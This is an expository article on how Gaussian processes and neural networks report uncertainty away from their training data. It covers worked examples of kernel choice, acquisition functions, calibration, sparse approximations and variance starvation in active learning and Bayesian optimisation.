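# Neural network uncertainty away from the training data, and its effect on active learning and Bayesian optimisation

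## Predictive uncertainty and the choice of the next data point

Active learning and Bayesian optimisation are machine learning methods for choosing which data to collect when observations are slow or expensive to obtain. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which inputs a person or an instrument should label, so that a model improves with few labels. In Bayesian optimisation, an algorithm searches for the input that gives the best value of a function, using a model of the function to choose each evaluation. Both rely on predictive uncertainty, the spread of values that a model assigns to the outcome at a given input, to judge where another observation would be worth collecting.

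Active learning is closely related to the statistical field of optimal experimental design. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, trace the information-based form of active learning to work by Lindley in 1956. Garnett (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization*, finds two of the standard Bayesian optimisation rules in a 1962 paper by H. J. Kushner. He also thinks the rise of deep neural networks was perhaps the most important cause of the method's later revival, because networks are so expensive to train that researchers needed an efficient way to tune them.

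Most of this work takes its uncertainty from Gaussian processes, which define a probability distribution over functions. Roberts, Dietze and Huggins (2026) point out in *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* that neural networks are the natural alternative when inputs have many dimensions and data are plentiful, although in practice a Bayesian treatment of a network requires heavy approximation. Networks also often assign little uncertainty to inputs away from the data, meaning inputs beyond the range of the training inputs or in a gap between them. An algorithm that queries where uncertainty is high can then pass over the regions where data are scarcest.

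### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data cannot reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction to risk analysis and reliability engineering, from which it reached machine learning in 2014.

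A coin of unknown bias shows how the two combine. Let θ be the probability of heads, and suppose that before the first toss every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss, y, splits into two parts:

Var(y) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ) = 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4

The first term is the randomness of a toss, averaged over all the coins this might be, and the second is the uncertainty about which coin it is. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the second term has fallen to about 0.00025 and the first has risen to almost 1/4, but their total is unchanged. Someone who looked only at the total would have no reason to stop tossing the coin. An active learner therefore needs the second, epistemic term on its own, or it will use up its queries on inputs whose outcomes are uncertain only because of noise.

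In a neural network, θ stands for the weights, and machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about these trained parameters, according to the review *Machine Learning* (2025). The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can shift. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of measuring an additional feature and adding it to the input, which can make part of the supposedly irreducible noise predictable. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that with finite data, both terms are only estimates of what further data would remove or leave, and that these estimates can be badly wrong. In the coin example, the model put the aleatoric part at 1/6 before the first toss, whereas the long-run figure for a fair coin is 1/4. Bickford Smith and colleagues consider the two-way division too coarse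 for all the uses researchers make of it, and would start from the decision at hand and its loss. The division is still good enough to explain most query rules, although a model computes both parts from its own assumptions.

### What calibration does and does not guarantee

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) defines a classifier as perfectly calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives class k the probability s, a fraction s belong to class k. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts held-out predictions into buckets by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bucket, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bucket.

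Such averages are taken over a particular set of inputs. Suppose a classifier gives confidence 0.9 everywhere. It is right 90% of the time in region A, which supplies 99% of the held-out data, and half the time in region B, which supplies the other 1%. Overall accuracy is 0.896, so the calibration error is 0.004, which most people would call excellent. If an algorithm then takes its queries from region B, the calibration error on those queries is 0.4. If region B had supplied no held-out data, no test on those data could have revealed the problem.

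Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured this effect in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and tested them on images altered by 16 kinds of distortion at five levels of intensity. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's outputs to fit held-out labels, gave low calibration error under mild distortion, but the error rose significantly as the distortion grew.

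A classifier can stay calibrated when the inputs change. Dong and colleagues prove that calibration carries over if and only if, among inputs with the same confidence score, the average true probability is the same in the old and new populations. In their example, a classifier whose score is symmetric about zero has the same calibration error on two bell-shaped input distributions, one centred at −0.5 and the other at 0.5. But checking their condition requires knowing the true probabilities at the new inputs, which a learner does not know. Another remedy is to reweight the old data to resemble the new. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) states that this requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same and the old inputs to cover the new ones. The second requirement fails away from the data. A good calibration score on held-out data from the training distribution is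 therefore not evidence for or against calibration on the inputs an active learner may want to explore.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing between inputs. As Ovadia and colleagues note, a classifier that returns the overall class frequencies for every input is perfectly calibrated, but it offers no guidance on what to query.

### The Gaussian process and its variance

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel determine the process completely. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance of the function values at x and x′.

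Given data, the distribution has an exact update. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, derive the posterior mean m(x) and the predictive variance v(x) at a new input x, for a process whose mean is zero before any data arrive:

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

v(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k(x)

For n training inputs, y is the column vector of observed values, and k(x), with a single argument, is the column vector of kernel values between x and each training input. K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, I is the identity matrix, ᵀ denotes the transpose, and ⁻¹ denotes the matrix inverse. The model assumes Gaussian observation noise with variance σ². The variance at x before any data is k(x,x), and the term subtracted from it is the reduction due to the observations. The resulting variance v(x) describes uncertainty about the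 function and is purely epistemic. The variance of a new noisy measurement at x is v(x) + σ².

For a given kernel and noise level, the variance of a Gaussian process's prediction depends only on where the observations lie, not on the observed values y, which enter only the mean.

The smallest case makes the formula concrete. Take the Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), where the lengthscale is the distance over which the kernel expects function values to stay related. Observe the function once, at 0, without noise. Then K = 1, σ² = 0, k(x,x) = 1 and k(x) = exp(−x²/2), so

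v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/2) · exp(−x²/2) = 1 − exp(−x²)

The variance is 0 at the observation, 0.22 at x = 0.5, 0.63 at x = 1 and above 0.999 at x = 3. Three lengthscales away, the observation has almost no effect on the prediction, and the variance is practically back to its starting value. With a lengthscale of ℓ, x/ℓ replaces x in the result. The variance is therefore reliable only if the kernel suits the function, and a poor choice can make a GP overconfident too.

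### The query loop

Nearly every method for choosing the next data point repeats the same cycle. It fits a model to the data so far, scores candidate inputs with an acquisition function computed from the model's predictions, queries the input with the highest score, adds the result to the data and fits the model again. For Bayesian optimisation, Candelieri describes a version that starts with a few randomly placed evaluations, to provide data for the first model, and ends when a stopping rule is met, typically when the budget runs out.

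In pool-based active learning, the candidates are a fixed collection of unlabelled inputs. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), for example, they are galaxies, and the labels describe their shapes. The aim is a model that predicts well on new inputs, so the labels matter only for how much they improve its predictions.

Bayesian optimisation aims to find a function's maximum, usually over a continuous space of candidates. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, recommends the method for functions that take minutes or hours to evaluate and have fewer than about 20 input dimensions. A model called the surrogate stands in for the slow function. It doesn't need to be accurate where the function is certainly low, whereas an active learner's model does.

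A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, consists of repeated choices that each earn a reward, and the aim is a high total over the whole run. Each query therefore gives up the reward that another option would have earned. Garnett shows that an algorithm that always picks the option with the highest predicted value can end up selecting the same point forever, because the predicted value can be highest at the best point seen so far. To escape, the algorithm must give some preference to uncertain options. In both optimisation and bandits, researchers call choosing uncertain inputs exploration and choosing promising ones exploitation.

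### Acquisition functions

Write s(x) for the standard deviation, the square root of v(x). The simplest acquisition function is maximum variance, which aims to reduce ignorance about the function as a whole:

a(x) = v(x)

On the interval from 0 to 3, with the single observation at 0 from the example above, this rule first queries x = 3, where the variance is greatest. The largest remaining variance is then 0.79, at the midpoint, so the next query is x = 1.5. After that, the variance at x = 0.75 is about 0.13. The algorithm could have planned both queries before observing any values, since the variance does not depend on them. This was possible only because the variance was high where data were missing.

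Optimisation needs the mean as well. The upper confidence bound favours inputs whose value could plausibly be high, with a number β ≥ 0 that sets the weight on exploration:

a(x) = m(x) + β s(x)

Expected improvement measures by how much, on average, a new evaluation would exceed the best value so far, f*, counting anything below f* as zero. For noiseless observations and a Gaussian prediction,

a(x) = (m(x) − f*) Φ(z) + s(x) φ(z), with z = (m(x) − f*)/s(x)

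where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. The score rises with both m(x) and s(x). Garnett warns that with noisy observations there is no general agreement on how to define it.

The rules can select different points from the same predictions. Suppose the observation at 0 had the value 1. The posterior mean is then exp(−x²/2), which falls from 1 towards 0 as x grows, while the variance rises. Maximum variance still queries x = 3. The upper confidence bound with β = 2 queries x ≈ 1.27, and expected improvement queries x ≈ 0.9, closer to the known good value. An error in s(x) would shift all three choices by different amounts.

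Thompson sampling uses no explicit bonus for uncertainty. It balances exploration and exploitation by drawing one function g at random from the posterior and querying the maximum of that function:

a(x) = g(x), with g drawn from the posterior

Exploration comes from the differences between posterior draws. Where the posterior has almost no spread, the draws are nearly the same, so an input there is chosen only if its mean is already high.

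For classification the predictions are class probabilities. Margin sampling seeks the input on which the classifier is closest to a tie, with p₁(x) and p₂(x) the largest and second-largest probabilities:

a(x) = −(p₁(x) − p₂(x))

Houlsby and colleagues class it as a heuristic. It uses only the final probabilities, so a tie between two classes that truly overlap scores as high as a tie that a few more labels would settle. They describe a similar fault in maximum entropy sampling, which queries the point whose label is most unpredictable and in classification can repeatedly choose points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions.

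Their own proposal, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is meant to separate the two cases. It scores an input by the mutual information between its label y and the model's parameters θ, that is, by how much the label should reduce uncertainty about the parameters:

a(x) = H[y | x, D] − E[H[y | x, θ]]

Here D is the data so far, H is entropy, and E averages over the parameter values that remain plausible given D. Entropy measures unpredictability, and is zero for an outcome that is certain and one bit for a fair coin. The first term is the entropy of the label after averaging the predictions of all plausible models. The second is the average entropy of the models' individual predictions. Computing the score this way made the rule practical because it doesn't require refitting for each candidate and each possible label.

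Suppose two equally plausible networks classify an image into one of two classes. If one gives the first class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, their average prediction of 0.5 has an entropy of one bit, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.08 bits. The BALD score is the difference, 0.92 bits. If both networks give 0.5, the score is zero because their predictions are the same, even though both are uncertain about the label. The score is also zero if both give 0.99, even when no training data resemble the image and the predictions match only because of how the networks happen to extrapolate. In regression with Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², the score reduces to ½ log(1 + v(x)/σ²), so BALD and maximum variance rank inputs identically.

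Labelling an input where the model is highly uncertain does not necessarily improve the model much. Paplhám and colleagues tested this on image datasets in which several people had labelled each picture, which let them calculate the model's true avoidable error at every input and query the inputs where it was largest. This did about as well as random selection or worse on one suite of datasets, and better than random selection on a dataset of facial ages. On both, selecting inputs by standard scores such as predictive entropy generally gave more useful labels. The value of a label depends on how it changes the retrained model across all the inputs that matter, so correcting a large error at a rare input may help very little.

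## What a Gaussian process reports away from its data, and when it is wrong

In the example with a single observation, the variance was almost back to its starting value three lengthscales from the observation. This return, called reversion to the prior, makes a Gaussian process useful for finding places where data are missing. The reversion follows from the variance formula, provided the kernel meets two conditions.

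The kernel must be stationary, meaning that k(x, x′) depends only on the separation between x and x′. The prior variance k(x, x) is then the same everywhere, and the examples below set it to 1. The correlation must also fade to zero with distance. Far from the data, every entry of k(x) is then close to zero, and so is the term that the formula subtracts from k(x, x). A periodic kernel is stationary, but its correlations repeat with distance instead of fading, so a GP with this kernel can have almost no variance at an input arbitrarily far from any observation.

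How far x must be from the data for its variance to stay close to the prior variance depends on the amount of data. If c is the largest correlation between the function value at x and the value at any of n training inputs, the observations can reduce the variance at x by at most nc²/σ². With a Gaussian kernel, a prior variance of 1 and 100 observations with noise variance 0.01, the reduction is at most about 0.001 if every observation lies at least four lengthscales from x. At three lengthscales the bound exceeds the prior variance, so it no longer rules out a large reduction.

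While the kernel settings stay fixed, a GP's variance does not depend on the observed values. Suppose the GP from the earlier example, having observed the value 1 at x = 0, now observes −1 at x = 0.5, where it had predicted 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.47. The new value is four standard deviations below the prediction, which suggests that the function varies faster than the kernel allows. The updated variance is still the same at every input as it would have been after an observation of exactly 0.88. The new observation's value can affect the variance only if someone refits the kernel settings, usually by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the model gives to all the observed values together. A GP's variance away from the data is therefore an assumption about the function, built into the kernel, and observations can test that assumption only at the inputs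 where they are made.

### The case against the Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel is probably the most popular, and packages such as GPy and scikit-learn use it by default. Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that it should never be a default, because the predictive variance it gives is far too small where data are missing.

In their illustration, Karvonen and Oates compare the Gaussian kernel with two Matérn kernels on a square that runs from −2 to 2 in both directions. Noiseless observations form a grid in one corner, where both coordinates lie between 1 and 2, and the lengthscale is 2. The Matérn parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. Functions drawn with ν = 1/2 are continuous but jagged, those with ν = 3/2 have one derivative, and the kernel approaches the Gaussian as ν grows. Under both Matérn kernels the variance rises rapidly outside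 the corner. Under the Gaussian kernel it is practically zero throughout the square where both coordinates lie between 0 and 1, which has no data in its interior, and it keeps shrinking over the whole domain as more points are added to the corner. The variance can therefore collapse at the moderate distances where a search usually takes place. This is consistent with reversion to the prior at great distances, because the domain is only two lengthscales wide.

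In one dimension, Karvonen and Oates prove a bound for noiseless data. Let L be the length of an interval in lengthscales. After n observations anywhere in the interval, the variance at every point x of the interval satisfies

v(x) ≤ 2(2L²)ⁿ / n!

With L = 1 and ten observations, the bound is below 0.0006 wherever the points are, even if they all lie in the first tenth of the interval. For the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, which is exp(−r/ℓ) at distance r, the variance beyond the last noiseless observation depends only on the distance to that observation. If the last of the ten points is a tenth of the way along the interval, the variance at the far end is 1 − exp(−1.8) = 0.83. On an interval two lengthscales long, the bound for the Gaussian kernel is useless with ten observations but falls below 0.00001 with thirty, because the factorial eventually outgrows any power.

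The proof uses the fact that, for noiseless data, v(x) is also a squared worst-case error. It is the error at x of the best prediction formed as a weighted sum of the observations, with the worst case taken over all functions up to a fixed size in a space defined by the kernel. The polynomial through the n points is one such weighted sum, so the square of its worst-case error is an upper limit on v(x). That error contains the function's n-th derivative divided by n!, and for the Gaussian kernel the derivatives grow more slowly than n!.

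In d dimensions, a similar bound holds if the observations include a grid with m points along each axis, with m replacing n and an extra factor of d. Another theorem shows that, even with noisy data, the variance tends to zero on every bounded part of the space if the inputs eventually fill some region densely, however small, but it gives no rate. But if all the observations in a plane lie on one line or one circle, the variance at any point off that curve stays above a positive limit, however many observations there are.

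With a Matérn kernel, by contrast, the variance at a point x can shrink to zero only if observations come arbitrarily close to x. Karvonen and Oates prove that when the nearest observation is a distance δ ≤ 1 from x, the variance at x is at least cδ^(2ν), where the constant c does not depend on the data.

The difference comes from analyticity. A function is analytic if, around every point, its Taylor series converges to the function. Sines and polynomials are analytic. A function that is exactly zero on one stretch and then rises smoothly is not, even if it has derivatives of every order, because its Taylor series at the point where the rise begins is zero and doesn't match the rise. If two analytic functions on a connected domain agree on any small open region, they agree everywhere. A GP with the Gaussian kernel models the unknown function as analytic, so enough data in one small region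 determine it everywhere. That is a very strong assumption, and few people who accept a software default intend to make it. Other analytic kernels have the same problem, including the inverse quadratic kernel, 1/(1 + r²/ℓ²).

Fitting the lengthscale to the data does not help, because a shorter lengthscale slows the fall of the variance uniformly across the domain. Karvonen and Oates show that shrinking the lengthscale as data arrive can make the variance fall at the modest rate typical of a Matérn kernel. The variance then falls at that rate everywhere, including the region with no observations, whereas a Matérn kernel reaches that rate only if the data cover the domain. Multiplying the kernel by a fitted constant also fails, because it rescales the variance uniformly.

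Noise makes the problem much less severe, as Karvonen and Oates acknowledge. To extrapolate from a tight cluster, a prediction must give the observations very large weights of opposite sign, which magnify any error. For ten equally spaced points in the first tenth of an interval, the polynomial that extrapolates to the far end uses weights of nearly 10¹⁴. Even rounding error is then enough to spoil the calculation. Software often adds a small artificial noise term (10⁻⁸ in GPy, 10⁻⁶ in GPyTorch) to keep the arithmetic stable, and this also weakens the extrapolation. The problem is most serious for computer simulations, where repeated runs give identical results and a noiseless model seems natural.

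The effect on queries depends on the acquisition function. Maximum variance only ranks the inputs by their variance, so it can still choose the far corner of the square even if the variance there is tiny. If the standard deviation is close to zero everywhere, the query chosen by the upper confidence bound depends on the mean alone. Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2 or 5/2 when there is no real prior knowledge. These kernels can also be overconfident, but much less so, and fitting their settings to the data often corrects the overconfidence.

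### Lengthscales and high dimensions

With any kernel, a lengthscale that is too long makes the GP overconfident. If the right lengthscale is 1 and the GP uses 3, a single noiseless observation leaves a variance of 0.11 at distance 1 under the Gaussian kernel, when it should be 0.63. If the lengthscale is too short, the variance returns to its prior value so close to each observation that the data barely change the GP's predictions elsewhere.

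In high dimensions the second error is more common, because distances between points grow with the number of dimensions. Two random points in a unit cube with d dimensions have an average squared distance of d/6. With a Gaussian kernel and a lengthscale of 0.5, points at that distance have a correlation of 0.14 in 6 dimensions, 0.0003 in 24 and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in 100. Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, found that with this lengthscale, even 5,000 evenly spread points in 24 dimensions were practically independent of each other under the model. Away from its data, such a GP reports high uncertainty that is nearly the same everywhere, so the variance no longer helps to choose between inputs.

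High variance does not guarantee exploration either. Many researchers had believed that expected improvement, in high dimensions, wastes its queries on the uncertain edges of the search space. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that it behaves differently when the observations are uncorrelated under the model and a candidate correlates with at most one of them. Let h > 0 be the height of the best observed value above the prior mean, in prior standard deviations. The correlation ρ between the next query and the best point so far then satisfies

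ρ √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) ≥ h

For h = 1 this gives ρ ≥ 0.54, which under a Gaussian kernel puts the next query within 1.1 lengthscales of the best point. For h = 2 the limit is about 0.75 lengthscales. The algorithm therefore searches locally, although nearly all of the space has the maximum variance. A slightly higher mean near a good observation raises expected improvement more than the small amount of extra variance farther away.

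Maximising the marginal likelihood does not always correct a lengthscale that is this badly wrong, because fitting usually works by gradient ascent from a starting value. If all the correlations are practically zero at that value, a small change in the lengthscale leaves them practically zero. The gradient can then be smaller than the computer's rounding error, and the lengthscale stays where it began. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, calculated when this happens for a pair of random points. With a starting lengthscale of 0.5, the probability that the pair contributes no usable gradient exceeds 99% from 205 dimensions for the Gaussian kernel, and from 1,040 dimensions for the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, whose correlations fade more slowly.

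Fitting failed somewhat earlier in their experiments, which used 500 random training points from two synthetic functions. With GPyTorch's default starting lengthscale of about 0.69, it failed at 200 dimensions for the Gaussian kernel and at 600 for the Matérn. When Xu and colleagues started the lengthscale at √d instead, fitting never failed in tests of up to 600 dimensions. With this change the Gaussian kernel also roughly matched the Matérn in Bayesian optimisation on problems with up to 388 variables. This result need not conflict with the case against the Gaussian kernel, because the bound of Karvonen and Oates requires a grid of mᵈ points. With ten points per axis, that is 100 observations in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. The bound therefore gives little reason to expect the collapse from a few hundred observations in hundreds of dimensions.

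Hvarfner and colleagues obtain longer lengthscales in another way, by placing a prior distribution on each lengthscale and shifting it upwards in proportion to √d, the rate at which distances grow. The prior's most probable value is about 0.5 in 6 dimensions and 16 in 6,392. At that value, two random points are typically two lengthscales apart whatever the dimension, so their correlation under a Gaussian kernel stays near 0.14. They tested the method on five applied problems with 124 to 6,392 variables, including car design and control of a simulated humanoid. It ranked first or second on each, ahead of most algorithms designed for high dimensions. Frazier's limit of about 20 dimensions was sensible advice in 2018, but a plain GP can now work well beyond it.

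Accurate uncertainty may not be why these GPs succeed. The scaled prior assumes that the function is simple enough to model across the whole space, and if the function varies quickly, the long lengthscales will make the GP overconfident. In *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025) dropped the prior, started the lengthscales at √d/10, maximised the marginal likelihood, and proposed some candidate queries close to the best points so far. This simpler method performed about as well as the scaled prior on four applied problems. They also measured how widely each algorithm searched, using the shortest path through all its queries, and the method with the scaled prior explored least on all four. Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that on problems with around 1,000 variables, good results come from local search and not from a well-fitted model.

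The test problems may also be easier than their number of variables suggests. When Papenmeier and colleagues examined the best solutions for the 124-variable car design, about 93 of the variables were usually at the edge of their permitted range, and setting those variables at random made the solutions only slightly worse. In a 180-variable problem based on DNA data, the same was true of about 111 variables. A GP can learn this trend towards the edge from few evaluations, which leaves most of the evaluations for the variables that matter.

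In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) matched the best methods on problems with 60 to 6,000 dimensions using GPs with linear kernels, after a geometric transformation that stops the search from running to the boundary. A GP with a linear kernel is Bayesian linear regression. It has a fixed number of coefficients, and once the data have determined them, it has little uncertainty left anywhere, even about a function that is far from linear. Doumont and colleagues used it on molecular design problems with more than 20,000 observations. Accurate uncertainty estimates are unlikely to explain that success, so good optimisation results in high dimensions are weak evidence that a surrogate's variance is accurate away from the data.

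### Approximations for large data sets

The exact GPs discussed so far require computation proportional to n³ and memory proportional to n², so they can't be used on very large data sets. The usual approximations introduce errors. Some replace the kernel with a finite set of random features, which causes variance starvation. Others summarise the data through the function values at m chosen inputs, called inducing points, where m is much smaller than n. The most widely used of these, the stochastic variational GP (SVGP), fits the positions of the inducing points along with the kernel settings.

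An SVGP can have almost no variance at an inducing point that is far from any data, as Wenger, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*, point out. The smallest case shows why. Take one inducing point z and one observation at x, with correlation c between the function values at the two places. The exact variance at z and the variance from the SVGP formula are

exact: 1 − c²/(1 + σ²)

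SVGP: σ²/(σ² + c²)

With c = 0.3 and σ² = 0.01, the exact variance is 0.91 and the approximate one is 0.10. The function value at x is partly related to the value at z and partly independent of it. When the SVGP updates its estimate of the value at z, it ignores the independent part and treats the noise σ² as the only source of error in the observation. More data make this worse. After 100 observations at x with a correlation of 0.1, the exact variance at z is still 0.99, while the SVGP gives 0.01. The SVGP keeps its full prior variance at inputs that have no correlation with any inducing point, so its variance is too small mainly near the inducing points.

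Fitting tends to move inducing points towards the data, which reduces this problem. Wenger and colleagues tested this by fitting SVGPs with 64 inducing points to 500 random inputs in 1 to 25 dimensions. The inducing points were closer to the data than random points would be, but their distance from the data, measured in lengthscales, increased with the dimension. By four dimensions, uncertainty about the function made up only a very small share of the total predictive variance at the inducing points, so an active learner would be unlikely to query there. The SVGP compensated by overestimating the noise, so its total uncertainty can look reasonable on held-out data even though it counts epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

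Computation-aware GPs avoid this by counting the limits of the computation as a source of uncertainty. Instead of all n observations, the method uses i weighted sums of them, with i much smaller than n, and then applies the exact GP update to those sums. Write S for the n-by-i matrix of weights. The variance is

vᵢ(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀS(Sᵀ(K + σ²I)S)⁻¹Sᵀk(x)

The i sums contain no more information than the full data, so for fixed kernel settings this variance is never below the exact GP's variance. It falls as i increases and equals the exact variance when i = n. The excess over the exact variance is uncertainty that more computation could remove without new data.

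An earlier version of the method was too slow for very large data sets and had no good procedure for choosing the kernel settings. Wenger and colleagues reduced the computation by letting each observation enter only one of the sums, and they fitted the weights together with the kernel. They could then train on 1.8 million observations of household electricity use in under five hours on a single graphics processor. On that data set the method was about as accurate as SVGP, and the share of held-out values inside its 95% intervals was closer to 95%. On a set of 391,000 road measurements its typical error was smaller, 0.16 against 0.28. An older inducing-point method did better on bicycle rental data.

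These tests held out a random tenth of each data set, so they measure calibration near the training data and not away from it. Away from the data, the method is supported by its mathematical guarantee, which applies only relative to an exact GP with the same kernel. If the kernel makes the exact variance too small, the computation-aware variance can be too small as well. Wenger and colleagues used a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2. Their method covers regression with Gaussian noise but not classification, and they left its use in Bayesian optimisation to future work.

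## Variance starvation: how a finite set of features runs out of uncertainty

Another way to speed up a Gaussian process (GP), besides using inducing points, is to replace its kernel with a finite number of features, which are fixed functions of the input. The GP then becomes Bayesian linear regression on those features. The computation needed for an update depends mainly on the number of features, so the method can handle far more observations than an exact GP. But once there are about as many observations as features, the data can remove almost all of the model's uncertainty, even at inputs far from any observation.

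Wang, Gehring and colleagues named this problem variance starvation in *Batched Large-scale Bayesian Optimization in High-dimensional Spaces* (2018, first online in 2017). They drew a function of one variable from a GP with a Gaussian kernel, sampled it only between −10 and 0.5, and fitted it with 1,000 random Fourier features. The confidence bounds were reasonable with 100 observations but worse with 1,000, and with 5,000 the predicted spread was very small compared with the scale of the mean predictions. The exact GP, given the same 5,000 observations, did not have this problem. The feature model's mean stayed fairly accurate near the data, so a test on held-out points from the sampled range would have revealed little of the problem.

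### Random Fourier features

Rahimi and Recht introduced random Fourier features in 2007 to speed up kernel methods in general. Terenin (2022), in *Gaussian Processes and Statistical Decision-Making in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, derives them from Bochner's theorem. By this theorem, every continuous stationary kernel with k(x,x) = 1 is an average of cosine waves:

k(x, x′) = E[cos(ωᵀ(x − x′))]

The kernel determines the distribution of the frequency ω. For a Gaussian kernel with lengthscale ℓ, the frequencies are Gaussian with standard deviation 1/ℓ, so the waves oscillate faster when the lengthscale is shorter.

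To approximate the kernel, one draws M/2 frequencies at random and averages their cosines. Because cos(a − b) = cos a cos b + sin a sin b, this average is the inner product of two vectors, one for each input:

φ(x) = √(2/M) (cos ω₁ᵀx, sin ω₁ᵀx, cos ω₂ᵀx, sin ω₂ᵀx, …)

The product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is then close to k(x, x′), and φ(x) has length 1 for every x. For two inputs so far apart that the true correlation is zero, the approximate correlation is typically about 1/√M in size, or 0.03 with 1,000 features. The error shrinks at this rate in any number of dimensions.

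The approximate GP is the linear model f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, whose M weights have independent standard normal priors. It is especially convenient for Thompson sampling because a single draw of the weights gives a complete function, which an optimiser can evaluate anywhere and maximise by following its gradient. An exact GP can only produce joint samples at a finite set of chosen inputs, and the computation required grows with the cube of the number of inputs.

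### Why the variance runs out

Let Φ be the n-by-M matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training inputs. The variance of the linear model at x is

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ(I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹φ(x)

The matrix ΦᵀΦ has M mutually perpendicular eigenvectors u₁, …, u_M, which serve as axes for the feature space. The eigenvalue λⱼ is the sum of the squared components of the observed feature vectors along uⱼ, so it measures how much the data reveal about that direction. In these terms,

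v(x) = Σⱼ (uⱼᵀφ(x))² · σ²/(σ² + λⱼ)

With no data, every λⱼ is zero and the variance is 1 everywhere. Each observation can make at most one more eigenvalue positive, so after n observations at least M − n directions still have their full prior variance. When n reaches M, there may be no such direction left. Every input has a feature vector of length 1, so if every λⱼ is much larger than σ², the variance is small at every input, however far it is from the data.

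An exact GP with a Gaussian or Matérn kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, so a finite data set always leaves some directions in feature space unconstrained. Predictions far from the data depend on those directions, because the inner product of two feature vectors is the kernel value, which is almost zero for distant inputs. A remote input's feature vector is therefore almost perpendicular to all the observed ones. With M features, at most M vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so once the observed vectors span the feature space, a new input's vector must overlap with them.

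One can calculate the whole decline in uncertainty for an idealised case with 1,000 features, a noise variance of 0.01, and observed feature vectors of length 1 spread evenly over 1,000 perpendicular directions.

| Observations | Directions without data | λ in each observed direction | Average variance over all directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.0099 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 5 | 0.0020 |

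For random Fourier features, this average is also the average variance at very remote inputs, because the waves have effectively random phases there and the feature vectors point in all directions equally often. Each of the first 100 observations has a squared correlation of about 1/1,000 with such an input. A single observation therefore removes a negligible share of the variance, but 100 remove a tenth of it and 1,000 remove nearly all of it.

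As the model's reported variance shrinks, its mean varies more from one data set to another. After 1,000 observations in this example, the mean at a remote input has a standard deviation of about 1 across data sets, because the fitted weights determine the prediction everywhere. The true function value there is unrelated to the data and also has a standard deviation of about 1. The typical error is therefore about 1.4, while the model reports a standard deviation of 0.1.

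### When the data fill the directions unevenly

Real data never spread this evenly. For a given number of observations, an uneven spread always leaves a higher average variance, because more data in a well-determined direction remove almost no further variance. If 5,000 observations are all at a single input, they determine only one direction and the average variance stays at 0.999.

Having more observations than features can therefore cause a complete collapse, but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose 5,000 observations are spread over an interval 100 lengthscales long, with a Gaussian kernel, 1,000 random Fourier features and noise variance 0.01. The waves are smooth and many have nearly the same frequency, so they can form fewer than 150 clearly different patterns on this interval. The data then determine fewer than 150 of the 1,000 directions, and a very remote input keeps at least 85% of its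 variance. The number of determined directions grows with the length of the interval, and grows much faster when the data fill a region in several dimensions. It is also larger for rougher kernels, because their frequencies are more widely spread.

Low noise and large data sets also contribute to variance starvation, but their effect is smaller. The variance in a direction has halved once its λ equals σ². With 5,000 observations and noise variance 0.01, this takes an average squared component of only two millionths per observation. Nearly identical inputs can therefore determine more directions than exact repeats would. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (Antorán Cabiscol, 2024) gives an example with 500 random features and 5,000 largely redundant observations placed close together, in which the model's extrapolation was arbitrary and its uncertainty away from the data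 was too low.

Errors can also appear well before the observations outnumber the features. Wilson, Borovitskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Sampling Functions from Gaussian Process Posteriors*, found visibly worse predictions away from the data with 2,000 features and only 1,000 observations. They explain that Fourier waves suit a stationary process, which behaves the same way everywhere, whereas a GP fitted to data is more uncertain in some places than in others. Each wave extends over the whole space, so adjusting its weight to fit data in one region changes the function everywhere else.

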